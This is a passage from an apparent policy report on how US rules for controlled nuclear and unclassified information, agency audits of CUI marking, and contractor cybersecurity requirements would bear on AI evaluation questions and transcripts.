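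UCNI has no automatic expiry date. A document stays controlled until a Reviewing Official, or an official who handles FOIA requests, decides that it no longer contains UCNI, crosses out the markings and adds a new one to record the decision.

### Access for citizens and non-citizens

UCNI does not require a security clearance. People can get routine access if they need the particular information for official duties or other work that the government has authorised, and if they belong to one of the groups listed in Part 1017. For US citizens, these include:

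- federal, state, local and tribal employees
- members of Congress and their staff
- members of emergency response organisations
- government contractors and consultants, including those who need the information to bid for a contract
- members of Energy Department advisory committees
- members of organisations that have a formal agreement with the government, such as a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement, under which a federal laboratory and a company do joint research

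Most of these groups are open to non-citizens too. A French engineer at an AI company could receive the security question if the company had a research agreement with the department and she needed the question for the test. The list for non-citizens leaves out congressional staff and would-be bidders, and it includes emergency responders only while they are responding to an emergency. A non-citizen outside all the groups can qualify by working on an activity that a senior department official has approved, which could admit a specialist from a British government institute to a joint test. The Secretary may impose extra controls on any non-citizen's access, but these rules suit an international AI company better than a NOFORN marking would.

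The Reviewing Official is the first person authorised to hold the document and can give it to others who qualify. Those people may pass it on in the same way, so access can spread through a testing team without a central office approving each reader.

Anyone else may apply for limited access. Suppose a university researcher with no government connection suspects that the reference answers are wrong. She sends a senior official her personal details, including her birthplace and citizenship, and explains what information she wants and why. She must also certify that she will follow the rules and understands the penalties. The official considers how sensitive the information is and how likely she is to leak it or use it illegally. The official must give her a decision, or a date for one, within 30 days.

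This is more than the general CUI rules offer an uninvited critic, but it has drawbacks. She must describe specific information that she has not seen, and she may not share it with anyone once she receives it. She could publish her opinion that the answers were wrong, but not the passages that proved it.

### Handling and penalties

The handling rules are about as strict as those for CUI on paper. Users must keep UCNI documents under their physical control while using them and lock them in a desk or cabinet afterwards, unless the area is secure. They may send the documents by first-class post in one opaque envelope marked "TO BE OPENED BY ADDRESSEE ONLY". Shredders must cut pages into pieces no larger than a quarter of an inch by two inches.

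Email, telephone calls and other electronic transmissions need encryption that meets federal standards. A computer that processes UCNI must follow the White House budget office's security guidance for federal systems or be certified for classified work. Part 1017 does not mention AI models, but a company that ran the security question would presumably need to meet these computer rules on every machine that handled the question or an answer containing UCNI.

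The penalties are much harsher than for ordinary CUI. Section 148 set the maximum civil penalty at $100,000 for each violation, and the Code of Federal Regulations now sets it at $337,966. The rules apply to anyone who has, had or needs authorised access, and to anyone who gains or tries to gain unauthorised access. An AI company's employee could therefore face a penalty even if the company's contract didn't mention UCNI. Even a negligent transfer counts as unauthorised dissemination. If someone puts UCNI at risk without breaking a specific rule, the Secretary can order that person to correct the problem and penalise them if they refuse.

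The department must give written notice of an alleged violation and allow 30 days for a reply. The accused person can later request a hearing before an administrative law judge, where the department must show that the violation more likely than not occurred. The judge sets the amount of the penalty based partly on the seriousness of the violation, the person's ability to pay and any earlier violations. Section 148 also makes violations of the UCNI rules subject to a criminal provision of the Atomic Energy Act, so a leak could lead to prosecution.

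### Withholding under the Freedom of Information Act

Section 148 supports withholding UCNI from FOIA requesters because it refers directly to Exemption 3, the FOIA exemption for information that another statute protects. The 2010 order requires officials to refuse requests for UCNI even if the document was unmarked when the request arrived.

Requesters can appeal within the department and then ask a court to review the decision. Section 148 also preserves congressional committees' right to receive the information. Congress repealed the statute's requirement for quarterly public reports in 2013, but Part 1017 still requires the Office of Classification to issue them. Each report must identify any new kind of information the office has decided is UCNI and explain why the restriction is no broader than necessary. Anyone can write to the office for a copy. A similar report on AI tests would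 let outsiders object to an overbroad category without seeing any dangerous answers.

### The changes of 2007 and 2008

The Energy Department proposed its revision in September 2007 because officials had been applying UCNI controls too broadly and the review process confused people. It published the final rule in June 2008, and the rule took effect that December.

Under the old system, a Controlling Official applied the adverse effect test and wrote guidance for Reviewing Officials to follow. The most common error was for Reviewing Officials to apply the test themselves, document by document. The department abolished the Controlling Official position and reserved the test for the Secretary or the Secretary's designee. It also added lists of the facilities that count, and it can extend these lists only by amending the regulation.

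The revision also ended a marking called "May Contain UCNI". Staff were meant to use it temporarily on documents that were likely to contain UCNI and were being sent to a Reviewing Official. The Department of Energy found "widespread misuse of the stamp", which it blamed on a lack of understanding. Documents that still carry the stamp remain under control until an official reviews them, so a careless decision from the 1990s can restrict a document today. AI testers would also be tempted to misuse such a marking, because they could stamp a thousand transcripts "may contain" in an afternoon but would need weeks to read them.

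Some of the changes broadened UCNI. The department extended the definition of defence programmes to facilities that could do weapons work but no longer do. Its example was gaseous diffusion, an old method of enriching uranium that might still help terrorists or countries seeking nuclear weapons. It also explained that a document does not count as public just because it once was. If a university library received a report in 1960 and nobody can find a copy there or anywhere else today, the department may protect its own copies.

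One commenter worried that a determined criminal could get a librarian to track down an old report. The department replied that a report anyone can find at a library, with or without a librarian's help, is public and cannot be UCNI. After another comment, it added government technical information services and depository libraries to its examples of public sources. It also agreed to allow informal conferences about alleged violations but rejected a request to raise the standard of proof for civil penalties.

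The Federal Register notice estimated that fewer than five federal entities had access to UCNI, not counting their contractors. It described the added cost to a company of protecting UCNI as negligible, because companies already protect trade secrets and employee records in similar ways. That cost estimate is a poor guide for AI tests, because controlling them would involve more organisations and far more documents.

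### The Defense Department's version and the CUI label

Congress gave the Defense Department its own UCNI authority in 1987, codified in the U.S. Code's *Control and physical protection of special nuclear material* (2022). The statute uses almost the same harm test as section 148 but covers only security measures for special nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium. The department's regulation, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), applies the statute to material under the department's control and to nuclear weapons in its custody.

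| | Energy Department | Defense Department |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Facility design, physical security and some formerly classified weapons information | Physical security |
| Who decides | A trained Reviewing Official using written guidance | Department staff, with a Reviewing Official to settle doubts and disputes |
| Marking | "Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information" or "UCNI" | "DoD UCNI" on the page and "(DCNI)" before each controlled passage |
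| Storage | Locked container or secured area | An unlocked desk is enough if the building has internal security after hours |
| Penalties in the statute | Civil and criminal | None |

The Defense Department's regulation lists eligible topics in detail, including alarm layouts, types of lock, guards' response times and shipment routes. It also states that information anyone can observe from a public area should not be UCNI. A test that asked a model to assess a base's fence from a roadside photograph would probably not qualify as UCNI, but one that used the base's alarm plan would. A 2016 amendment to the statute protects information from state disclosure laws when the department shares it with state and local governments, such as the police near a base.

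Both kinds of UCNI can also be CUI. The National Archives lists Part 1017 in the CUI Registry as a CUI Specified authority, so an Energy Department document under that rule carries the banner "CUI//SP-UCNI". It lists section 148 as a Basic authority. The older markings remain in use alongside the new ones. The Department of Defense's *Unclassified Control Nuclear Information* page, which covers the Energy Department's version, still requires the full name at the bottom of every page and a warning about civil and criminal penalties.

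Part 1017 is a Specified authority, so its own access rules apply. A reader needs a specific reason to see UCNI, beyond the "lawful government purpose" that is enough for ordinary CUI. It is less clear how UCNI fits with ISOO's September 2026 notice, which requires a decontrol date or event with all CUI. Under Part 1017, an official decides when control ends, so a date on the front page might only be a reminder to review the document.

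### A question written from open literature

Suppose an engineer at an AI company writes her own question about stealing nuclear material. She works from textbooks, journal articles and published conference papers, and has no contact with the government. She may combine scattered facts into a question and answer more dangerous than the Energy Department employee's. Because they are not Government information, they still would not be UCNI, and no official would reach the adverse effect test.

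That limit comes from the regulation. Section 148 refers only to "unclassified information" about the three subjects and does not state that the government must own or control it. The Energy Department's old rules separately exempted non-government information, but the 2007 proposal deleted that exemption because the criteria already excluded such information. In principle, the department could try to revise Part 1017 again to cover private work. But stopping a company from publishing what its engineer had found in a library would invite a First Amendment challenge, and the information would still have to concern the government's defence programmes.

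The definition applies to facts as well as documents, which complicates joint work. Suppose the company shows its draft to NNSA, which has worked with the AI company Anthropic on nuclear risks from its models, and an NNSA expert corrects the reference answer using a detail from a plant's security plan. The corrected answer may now be UCNI, though the company can still publish its original draft. Even replying "your answer is right" might reveal a government fact, because it would confirm an outsider's guess about a weakness. Before the review, the company and NNSA would need to agree on how to handle the expert's comments.

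The model's own answers raise a similar problem. If the company runs its question for its own research and the model guesses a real gap in a plant's defences, the Energy Department might argue that it already controlled that fact. The company could reasonably reply that the government neither supplied the fact nor asked anyone to produce it. If the company ran the same test under a contract for NNSA, the answer would be information produced for the government and could be UCNI.

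Export controls or the Atomic Energy Act's rules on Restricted Data may still apply to material outside UCNI. The UCNI rules do not cover biology, even when a government scientist draws a test question from unpublished government records.

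## What audits found about marking and adoption

If a federal agency labelled an AI test as CUI, its staff would have to mark it correctly, store it properly and decide who could see it. Auditors who checked how agencies handle ordinary documents, such as policies, memorandums and training materials, found slow adoption of CUI and inconsistent marking. They have much less evidence on whether agencies restrict information too much, which is the greater worry for an outside scientist who wants to check a test.

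### The labels before CUI

CUI replaced labels such as "For Official Use Only" at the Defense Department, "Sensitive But Unclassified" at the State Department and "Law Enforcement Sensitive" at law enforcement agencies.

For *Information Sharing* (2006), the Government Accountability Office (GAO) asked 26 large agencies which labels they used, and they reported 56. One agency had 16 of them, according to GAO's summary. The Commerce Department reported eight, including "Trade Sensitive Information" and "Census Confidential". It did not systematically review how staff used any of the eight, and it reported no specialised training for the people who applied them. Any Defense Department employee could mark a document "For Official Use Only", also without special training or review.

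GAO's *Managing Sensitive Information* (2006) looked more closely at that Defense label and at the Energy Department's equivalent, "Official Use Only". Neither department required training or oversight, so officials could not be sure that staff followed their department's policies, according to a passage quoted in beSpacific's *Agency Management of Sensitive Information Questioned by GAO*.

The Task Force on Controlled Unclassified Information (2009), led by the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security, counted again, but apparently nobody in the government knew the exact number. The task force reported more than 100 markings and at least 130 sets of labelling or handling rules, while its summary put the number of regimes at "over 107". FAS's *New Framework Proposed for “Sensitive” Govt Info* noted that an appendix listed 117 markings and described the list as partial.

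The labels caused problems mainly when agencies shared documents. Two agencies could use the label "For Official Use Only" with different rules, so a person who received similar documents from both had to handle them differently. A local police officer who received a federal document marked "sensitive", with no indication of which rules applied, might hesitate to share it with the fire service. The Task Force on Controlled Unclassified Information also found that weak training, oversight and accountability led staff at many agencies to protect too much information. Its report was the basis for the 2010 order, according to an archived web page, *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI) Expanded Beyond the ISE*.

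### Adoption by September 2024

Nearly fourteen years after that order, about half of federal agencies had a finished CUI policy, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). ISOO asked 15 cabinet departments and 67 independent agencies how much progress they had made by the end of September 2024 on three requirements.

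| Requirement | Deadline | Complete | Pending | Non-compliant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency CUI policy | December 31, 2020 | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| Physical safeguards | December 31, 2021 | 51% | 44% | 5% |
| Information systems | December 31, 2021 | 41% | 54% | 5% |

These percentages are shares of agencies, not documents, so the Marine Mammal Commission counts as much as the Defense Department. Cabinet departments were ahead on policy, which 11 of the 15 had finished, but they were no further along on the practical work. Seven reported complete physical safeguards, and five reported complete information systems. Only Commerce, Defense and Justice reported completing all three.

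Commerce and Energy are the departments most likely to hold AI test material, because CAISI is part of Commerce and NNSA is part of Energy. Energy had finished its policy and physical safeguards but did not expect to meet the requirement for information systems until January 2, 2027. That requirement matters most for AI tests because the questions and transcripts are computer files. Systems that hold CUI must meet at least a "Moderate" standard of confidentiality, meant for information whose exposure could have significant but not catastrophic consequences. The standard would suit a set of harmless questions better than a working method for making a pathogen more dangerous.

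A biology test might involve the Department of Health and Human Services, which expected to finish its systems at the end of 2026. The Department of Homeland Security gave no completion date for its systems.

Some agencies expected to take much longer. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the intelligence agencies, expected to finish its policy by the end of 2029. The Interior Department expected to have physical safeguards in place by September 30, 2031, almost ten years after the deadline. Even the National Archives, which runs the CUI programme, had not finished its own policy or information systems and was aiming to finish both by January 1, 2026.

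ISOO offered two explanations for the delay. The COVID-19 pandemic closed offices while agencies were supposed to be writing their policies. Then, in June 2022, the White House's National Security Council began a review that could have revised or replaced the 2010 order, and many agencies slowed down or stopped to wait for the result. In September 2022, ISOO told agencies to keep protecting CUI during the review, which continued through 2024 without producing a new policy.

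Agencies supplied all these figures themselves. The projected dates show only what agencies expected in 2024, and many have now passed.

### Missing marks

A department can finish its policy long before its staff follow it. The Defense Department reported that it had completed all three requirements, but its inspector general, an internal watchdog, has twice reported that staff often leave out the required marks.

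The Senate Armed Services Committee ordered the first of these reviews, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD’s Implementation and Oversight of the Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023). Auditors examined ten parts of the department and three contractors. They left out four intelligence agencies that had a waiver to keep marking some material "For Official Use Only."

The auditors asked each office to list its documents containing CUI, then checked the markings on up to 45 from each list. Defense rules require "CUI" at the top and bottom of a document and a "designation indicator" on the first page. The indicator is a block of text that names the responsible organisation and office, the CUI categories, any limit on distribution, and a contact. Of the 300 documents from the department itself, 145 (48%) had no designation indicator, 139 (46%) lacked "CUI" at the top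 and bottom, and 26 (9%) had faulty paragraph markings. All 300 came from nine offices because the tenth, U.S. Space Command, did not yet have a CUI programme.

An Army support command, a Navy carrier strike group and an Air Force intelligence wing produced 110 of the 145 documents without a block, although they supplied fewer than half of the sample. All 44 of the Army command's documents lacked one. The other six offices left the block off 20% of their documents. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, whose work on weapons of mass destruction is closest to the subject of a dangerous AI test, left it off only two of 43.

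Officials at the three worst offices partly blamed old forms and software that still inserted "For Official Use Only". For example, when Army staff loaded a document into a central registry, they could choose only "Unclassified" or "For Official Use Only". An Army training command asked for CUI options in a related database in January 2021 and, as of 2023, expected them by May 2025. Elsewhere, staff forgot the marks or did not realise that documents written before a final decision needed them.

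An agency running AI tests could avoid some of this trouble by having its testing software mark transcripts as it creates them. The agency would first have to decide which transcripts contain CUI, since marking all of them would prevent missing marks but also put marks on transcripts that don't need them.

Emails were marked less reliably than documents, but the sample was very small. The auditors chose 370 people, searched the emails each had sent on one random day for words such as "CUI", and found 31 messages to check. Of these, 27 lacked "CUI" at the top and bottom. The search would have missed any email that contained controlled information but none of the search words.

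The auditors also requested training records for 372 staff and found that 84 had no current certificate. Half of those 84 worked at Space Command.

Contractors marked their documents much better. Of 103 documents, three lacked "CUI" at the top and bottom and one lacked a designation indicator. However, 39 of the 103 were documents that one contractor had received from the government, so they aren't evidence of how well that contractor marks its own.

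### Why the Defense figures disagree

The DoD Office of Inspector General returned to the subject in a January 2026 advisory, *DoD Policy and Training on Dissemination Controls for Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2026), which compared the 48% with much lower figures from the department's own checks and added a new count.

| Who checked | What they checked | Share without a designation indicator |
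|---|---|---|
| DoD Office of Inspector General, 2023 | 300 documents from nine offices | 48% |
| The department's own components | More than 48,000 documents from 2023 | 9% |
| The department's own components | 26,000 documents from 2024 | 11% |
| DoD Office of Inspector General, 2026 | 40 types of document from four earlier reviews | 70%, including types that still used "For Official Use Only" |

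The inspector general concluded that the problem was "more pervasive" than it appeared from the department's figures. That may well be true, but comparing the percentages cannot prove it because each check measured something different.

The 2023 auditors took similar numbers of documents from large and small offices. The Air Force wing listed 3,139 documents and supplied 45, while a small office that works with local communities listed 12 and supplied all of them. The auditors called the sample "nonstatistical", so the 48% is not a valid estimate of the rate for the whole department. Even for these nine offices alone, a correct average would give the Air Force wing far more weight.

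The department's checks covered many more documents, but its components were checking their own work. The checks also covered later documents. The department began recording marking errors in 2023, the year the inspector general recommended regular checks, so better marking might explain part of the difference.

The 2026 count was by document type, so dozens of similar orders to send military equipment to Ukraine, for example, counted as one. All four earlier reviews concerned military aid to Ukraine, so the 70% figure reflects a narrow part of the department's work. That figure also combines documents that had no block with documents that carried the old label.

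The evidence shows that some Defense offices mark CUI very badly and others do it well. It does not establish an average.

None of these percentages measures leaks, either. A missing block makes it harder for readers to know who controls a document and who may have it, so someone could send it to the wrong person. But an unmarked document remains controlled under the CUI rule and may never leave the office. Complete markings also don't prevent a leak if someone steals an answer key.

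Marking errors also occur in classified documents. ISOO's inspectors found errors or discrepancies in 34% of the 161 classified documents they read at five agencies in fiscal year 2024. The most common was a missing list of sources. An agency that classified its AI tests to get stricter protection would still face marking errors.

### Excessive marks and the complaint from Congress

Staff can restrict documents too much by marking a document as CUI when it does not qualify, or by limiting one that does qualify to too few readers.

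In its 2023 audit, the DoD Office of Inspector General accepted each office's statement that its documents contained CUI without checking them against the definition, so the audit did not measure how often staff mark documents that do not qualify. An agency could therefore pass the same audit after marking an embarrassing AI test score that does not qualify as CUI, as long as it completed the marking block correctly.

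Of the 40 types of document in the 2026 review, 12 had a designation indicator, and all 12 also carried a limited dissemination control. Eight used either FED ONLY, which restricts a document to federal staff, or FEDCON, which also allows contractors. The DoD Office of Inspector General suspected that staff were choosing these limits by default. The mandatory training course listed "None" as an option but did not explain when to choose it. However, the inspector general concluded only that staff "may" have restricted the documents unnecessarily, and 12 types of document about aid to one country are a small sample for judging a whole department.

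When the Senate Armed Services Committee ordered the 2023 audit, it raised concerns that Defense offices were applying dissemination controls without a legitimate reason and so reducing transparency. The auditors found that the official definitions of FED ONLY and FEDCON do not cover Congress, which is outside the executive branch. An official who read the definitions literally could conclude that a congressional committee was not allowed to see a document with either marking.

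An official at the National Archives told the auditors that the controls were not meant to keep documents from Congress or impede its oversight. The Defense Department agreed to ask the Archives to clarify the definitions and to write guidance on using them.

More than two years later, the DoD Office of Inspector General found that the department's website still gave conflicting advice. An FAQ page suggested that staff could share FED ONLY and FEDCON documents with Congress, while the page defining the controls excluded Congress. The inspector general recommended correcting the advice and making "None" the default choice. The department agreed, corrected its website and several training aids before the advisory came out, and promised to revise its main CUI instruction, its marking guide and its training course.

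The contradiction in the guidance is well documented, but its effects are less clear. Neither review counted cases in which Congress asked for a document and an official withheld it because of a CUI marking.

The same habit could keep scientists out of an AI test. If an agency's software stamped all transcripts FEDCON, a university virologist with no federal contract could not read them, even if the agency wanted her opinion. In 2023, after the auditors recommended a department-wide tool for marking documents automatically, the deputy head of the Pentagon's weapons-testing office raised a related worry. The official had seen offices apply CUI inconsistently in their written guides, and feared that staff with the new tool would go on marking documents that didn't need it. The DoD Office of Inspector General agreed that the department should fix the inconsistencies first.

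### Conflicting agency rules

CUI was supposed to give every agency the same rules. *Complex, Confusing, and Costly* (2021), a paper by the Intelligence and National Security Alliance (INSA), argued that it had not done so. INSA, whose members include many government contractors, surveyed its member firms, but the paper does not give the number of replies. It is therefore better evidence of what contractors complain about than of how many have those problems.

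Their main complaint was that agencies added their own requirements. A company working for several agencies might need different training, storage or computer controls for each. Contracting staff, who are seldom security experts, often had to settle the details. ISOO encouraged agencies with conflicting practices to negotiate agreements with each other. INSA predicted that these agreements would produce another set of inconsistent rules.

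In its 2016 response to public comments on the CUI rule, ISOO said that the rule did not forbid agency-specific policies and that agencies were expected to write policies for carrying out the programme. This is reasonable up to a point, because each agency has to name its own officials and organise its own training, but it does not help a contractor whose two customers have incompatible requirements. ISOO has since described a standard contract clause as a key way to make agencies treat outside organisations consistently, and the government proposed one in June 2026.

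All CUI Basic categories share the default handling rules, so INSA's further objection that each of CUI's 125 categories had its own requirements overstates the problem. INSA was also partly mistaken in arguing that information marked "For Official Use Only" lost its protection when that label ended. ISOO had explained in 2016 that the underlying law still applies to CUI with a missing or incorrect mark. However, a contractor holding an old document may not know whether that law covers it.

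AI companies might have more reason to share INSA's concern about ownership. When a contractor uses its own technology in government work, the agency might mark the whole product as CUI. INSA feared that the company could then have trouble using its technology for other customers, and that some companies would keep their best work away from the government to avoid the risk. It asked for a clear statement that a CUI marking does not restrict the company that supplied the information.

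INSA also complained that the government had no standard method for calculating what CUI cost or for letting contractors recover the expense. It cited a December 2020 memorandum in which John Ratcliffe, then Director of National Intelligence, asked the President to cancel the programme. Ratcliffe called it "vastly overcomplicated" and estimated that it would cost the intelligence agencies alone more than $1 billion. The figure was a forecast by an official who wanted to end the programme, so it warrants some caution.

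Defense Department staff also had trouble with their own department's guidance. The Army told the DoD Office of Inspector General that the main CUI instruction had only 37 pages, while the rules for classified information ran to hundreds. The office replied that the instruction and an accompanying guide were detailed enough, except on the FED ONLY and FEDCON markings.

By 2026 it had also found that some guidance implied staff should leave the dissemination line blank when a document needed no extra limit, while the department counted a blank line as an error. The department recorded missing information in the blocks of 4% of documents from 2023 and 7% of those from 2024. The inconsistency casts a little doubt on these figures, because some of the staff who prepared those documents may have followed the guidance correctly.

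### ISOO's own performance

ISOO is supposed to sort out such disagreements, and its own record came under review in the NARA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of NARA’s Information Security Oversight Office* (2024). NARA is the official abbreviation for the National Archives. An accounting firm, Williams Adley, carried out the audit, which covered January 2021 to June 2023. It concluded that ISOO had not actively performed or fully documented six of its twelve CUI duties:

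- ISOO had held no meetings of the CUI Advisory Council, which represents the agencies, since June 2022.
- It could not document timely approval of CUI categories.
- It could not document timely review and approval of agencies' CUI policies.
- It had not updated the Registry's change log since September 2022.
- It had limited records of its guidance on oversight and on how agencies should inspect their own programmes.
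- It could not document timely handling of disputes, complaints and suggestions.

Four of the six findings concern missing or limited records, so ISOO may have done some of the work without recording it. The findings are still worrying for AI tests, which might need ISOO to provide a new category or rule on a disputed marking.

The auditors also found that ISOO had no written procedure for deciding which agencies must report on CUI. Staff relied on memory and past practice. This is a reason to treat the adoption figures for 2024 as approximate.

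ISOO's managers blamed limited resources and the White House review, saying the review led some agencies to resist oversight while they waited for new rules. They had also suspended the advisory council so that ISOO could take part in the review. They generally agreed with the findings and chose not to submit formal comments. The NARA Office of Inspector General recommended written procedures and a plan for measuring how well the programme works, which INSA had also found lacking. ISOO's notices of September 2026 suggest it has become more active since then.

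### Controls that never end

A survey of agencies' policies from before CUI, described by the History News Network, found that only the Agriculture Department's policy made markings expire, after ten years at most. None of the policies gave anyone a way to challenge a marking.

The CUI rule now provides for both, but the Defense reviews did not check whether staff remove controls when they are no longer needed. The designation indicator that the DoD Office of Inspector General looked for in 2023 has five lines, none of them for a decontrol date. A document could therefore pass every test in that audit without stating when its controls should end. Under ISOO's 2026 notice, Defense staff will have to add a decontrol date or event somewhere.

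Old labels can also remain because the Defense Department does not require staff to replace "For Official Use Only" on existing documents. Staff need to consider CUI markings only when they use the information in a new document.

The complaint that CUI controls outlast their purpose is plausible, but these audits did not measure how often it happens. To find out, auditors would need to review old documents to see whether each still needed protection. This would be easier for AI tests than for most government records if agencies kept a list of their question sets and the date they retired each one. An auditor could then compare that list with the sets still marked CUI.

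## Controlled material on contractors' systems and in AI models

The auditors looked mainly at documents in government offices, but an AI test usually has to run on a company's computers. The CUI rule applies to those computers only through contracts and other agreements. The Defense Department has put CUI security rules in its contracts since 2017, but civilian agencies such as the Commerce Department still have no common clause.

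### The security standard and the defence clause

The technical rules come from NIST SP 800-171, which describes how organisations outside the government should protect CUI on their computers. Revision 2, the version that binds defence contractors, has 110 requirements in 14 groups, including access control, system monitoring, incident response and security assessment, according to the National Law Review's *CMMC Phase 2*. Revision 3, published in May 2024, has 17 groups and adds requirements on subjects such as software inventories, according to *FAR Council Proposes Revised CUI Safeguarding and Incident-Reporting Framework* (2026) by the law firm Mayer Brown.

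The Defense Department's acquisition clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, requires contractors to follow Revision 2, report cyber incidents within 72 hours, and preserve images of the affected computers. They must also pass these duties on to certain subcontractors, according to Mondaq's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements*. If an AI company hired a small security firm to write controlled questions for a Defense Department test, the firm would probably have to meet the same 110 requirements.

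A contractor that keeps this information in an outside cloud must ensure that the cloud's security is equivalent to FedRAMP Moderate. FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, vets commercial cloud services for government use, and Moderate is the middle of its three main levels. The cloud requirement matters for AI tests because most testers use models through an outside cloud.

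### CMMC and its pause

The Defense Department uses the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check that contractors do what the clause requires. The department established it in 2020, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), and began adding it to contracts on November 10, 2025.

| Level | Information covered | Security requirements | What contracts may require during the pause |
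|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Non-public information provided or produced under a contract | 15 | A self-assessment every year |
| 2 | CUI | The 110 in NIST SP 800-171 Revision 2 | A self-assessment every three years, with a yearly statement that the company still complies |
| 3 | Certain CUI | The same 110, plus 24 from a companion publication, NIST SP 800-172 | No Level 3 assessment |

A second phase, due on November 10, 2026, would have required many companies with CUI to pass an assessment by an accredited outside firm. The department, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War, suspended that phase on July 13, but the 110 requirements still apply. In the meantime, the department will rely on self-assessments and "select government-led assessments," according to its *About CMMC* page. A September 3 memo instructed contracting officers to remove the outside assessments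 from solicitations and existing contracts, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2*.

The department gave a task force 60 days to review the scheme. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that by late October the task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps. *CMMC Pause*, a summary by the security company Hive Systems, lists clearer CUI marking, a move to Revision 3 and a narrower restart of the second phase among the options. The department had not approved any of them by the end of October, and the pause was still in force when a House subcommittee held a hearing on November 18.

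Cost was the department's main reason for the pause. It cited Small Business Administration estimates of $593,800 per certification for a small business that needs an outside assessment and about $388,600 for one that can assess itself. The second figure is nearly two-thirds of the first, which suggests that the outside assessment accounts for less than half the expense, although the estimates may describe different kinds of firm. Many companies that answered the department's request for comments complained about software licences, specialised systems, documentation and uncertainty over what they had to protect, and the pause does not remove those costs.

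At the November hearing, the head of SmartCert, a company with five employees, said it had been quoted just under $200,000 to prepare for a Level 2 assessment, pay the assessor and fix any faults. A large AI company already has security staff and could afford this much more easily than a university laboratory or a small firm that writes biology questions. Cummings (2026), in *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*, reported that EDUCAUSE, a higher education technology association, had asked the department for more flexible requirements and better access to its compliance experts.

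Witnesses also told the subcommittee that unclear markings make companies secure a whole package of data when only a small part needs protection, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. One manufacturer said she cannot redact an engineering drawing without losing details her suppliers need. AI tests are easier to divide because each question stands alone. If eight of a hundred answers contain CUI, the tester can run those eight items on a secure system and the rest as usual.

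### The proposed government-wide rule

On June 23, 2026, the council that writes federal purchasing rules proposed a standard CUI clause for civilian and defence contracts. Contractors would have to meet Revision 3 on their systems and report CUI incidents within 72 hours of discovering them. The clause could cover commercial products and services, except those sold off the shelf. The comment period closed on July 23. The proposal gives no timetable for implementation, and it appears not to be final as of late 2026.

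For each contract involving CUI, the agency would fill in a form stating what the information is, where the contractor will keep it, and what the contractor must mark. An agency buying an AI test could use the form to settle in advance whether transcripts and the model's answers count as CUI.

Contractors would also have to tell the agency within 72 hours if they found material they believed was unmarked CUI, and protect it while they waited for a decision. EDUCAUSE asked the council for objective signs of "clear evidence" that information is unmarked CUI. The same difficulty would arise with AI transcripts, because an engineer who found an unexpected and alarming answer would have to judge whether it was controlled. The next thousand transcripts might contain several more such answers.

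Outside review would be cheaper if the rule exempted reviewers' computers that only display a remote desktop. Such a computer sends keystrokes and mouse movements and receives video, while the CUI stays on the secure server. A university virologist could then read a transcript on an ordinary office computer, and her university would not have to secure its own network for CUI. Two of the companies at the November hearing proposed something similar for defence suppliers.

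### False claims about security

A contractor that bills the government while knowingly failing to meet its contract's security terms can be sued under the False Claims Act. On November 3, 2026, the Justice Department announced a $13 million settlement with two related aerospace companies, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace. It is the largest so far under the department's Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative, according to the law firm Steptoe's *The Cost Of Cyber Noncompliance* (2026).

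The government alleged that between January 2018 and October 2024 the companies claimed payment while they lacked required controls, security plans, plans to fix known weaknesses and proper assessments. From February 2023 they also allegedly stored defence information with a cloud provider without ensuring that the provider met the FedRAMP Moderate standard or its equivalent. Under the Defense Department's scoring method, a contractor starts with 110 points and loses points for each unmet requirement. Outside consultants found weaknesses that would have produced a score of −59 in 2018 and 21 in 2024.

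The Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) notes that the companies did not admit liability and that the allegations did not identify any particular cyberattack or breach. The case began with a lawsuit by ILC's former director of cybersecurity, who will receive $2.35 million of the settlement. The Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million* describes a similar, smaller case, in which MORSE, a Massachusetts company, allegedly billed the Army and Air Force when it knew that it had not met their cybersecurity requirements.

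The cloud allegation is the most relevant one for AI testers. A defence contractor that pastes controlled questions into an ordinary commercial chatbot might be breaking the same requirement, and could owe money even if nobody steals the questions.

### Paragraph 7 of the AI notice

To test a model on a question, a tester has to enter the question into an AI system. In Notice 2026-01, dated March 30, 2026, ISOO (2026) told agencies when they may enter CUI into such a system. Paragraph 7 prohibits agency staff from entering CUI or classified information into an AI system if the system has internet access, if it has a link to computers or networks that the agency does not control, or if it is "otherwise connected" to environments without the necessary security.

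On a literal reading, an internet connection is enough to bar a system. So is a connection to computers that the agency does not control, which almost every commercial model has. Agency staff could not put a CUI question to a company's newest model, even through a cloud that the government had vetted for CUI.

A looser reading takes the word "otherwise" as a sign that the first two connections are examples of the third, so an internet link matters only if it exposes the information to an environment below the CUI standard. Other parts of the notice fit this reading better. Paragraph 8 advises agencies to bring in their information, security and CUI officials to assess the nature of each AI system, but there would be little to assess if any internet link settled the question. Paragraph 9 describes, without disapproval, systems that take in public web data while protecting what the user types.

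The paragraph is also carelessly drafted. Its third condition covers environments that lack accreditation for classified information "or that meet the standards for protection of CUI". Read literally, this would prohibit connections to environments that protect CUI properly. ISOO presumably meant "do not meet", and the error weakens the case for reading the rest strictly literally. The looser reading is probably right, but a cautious agency lawyer could defend the strict one until ISOO rewrites the sentence.

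The prohibition applies to "agency personnel", and ISOO announced the notice as guidance on "agency handling". An engineer at an AI company must instead follow the company's contract, so she might be free to enter a question into a system that agency staff could not use. However, an agency that read paragraph 7 strictly would probably write the same ban into its contracts.

### Open, closed and one-way systems

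The notice also describes three types of AI system to help officials discuss them. The names do not refer to the company OpenAI or to open-weight models, which anyone can download.

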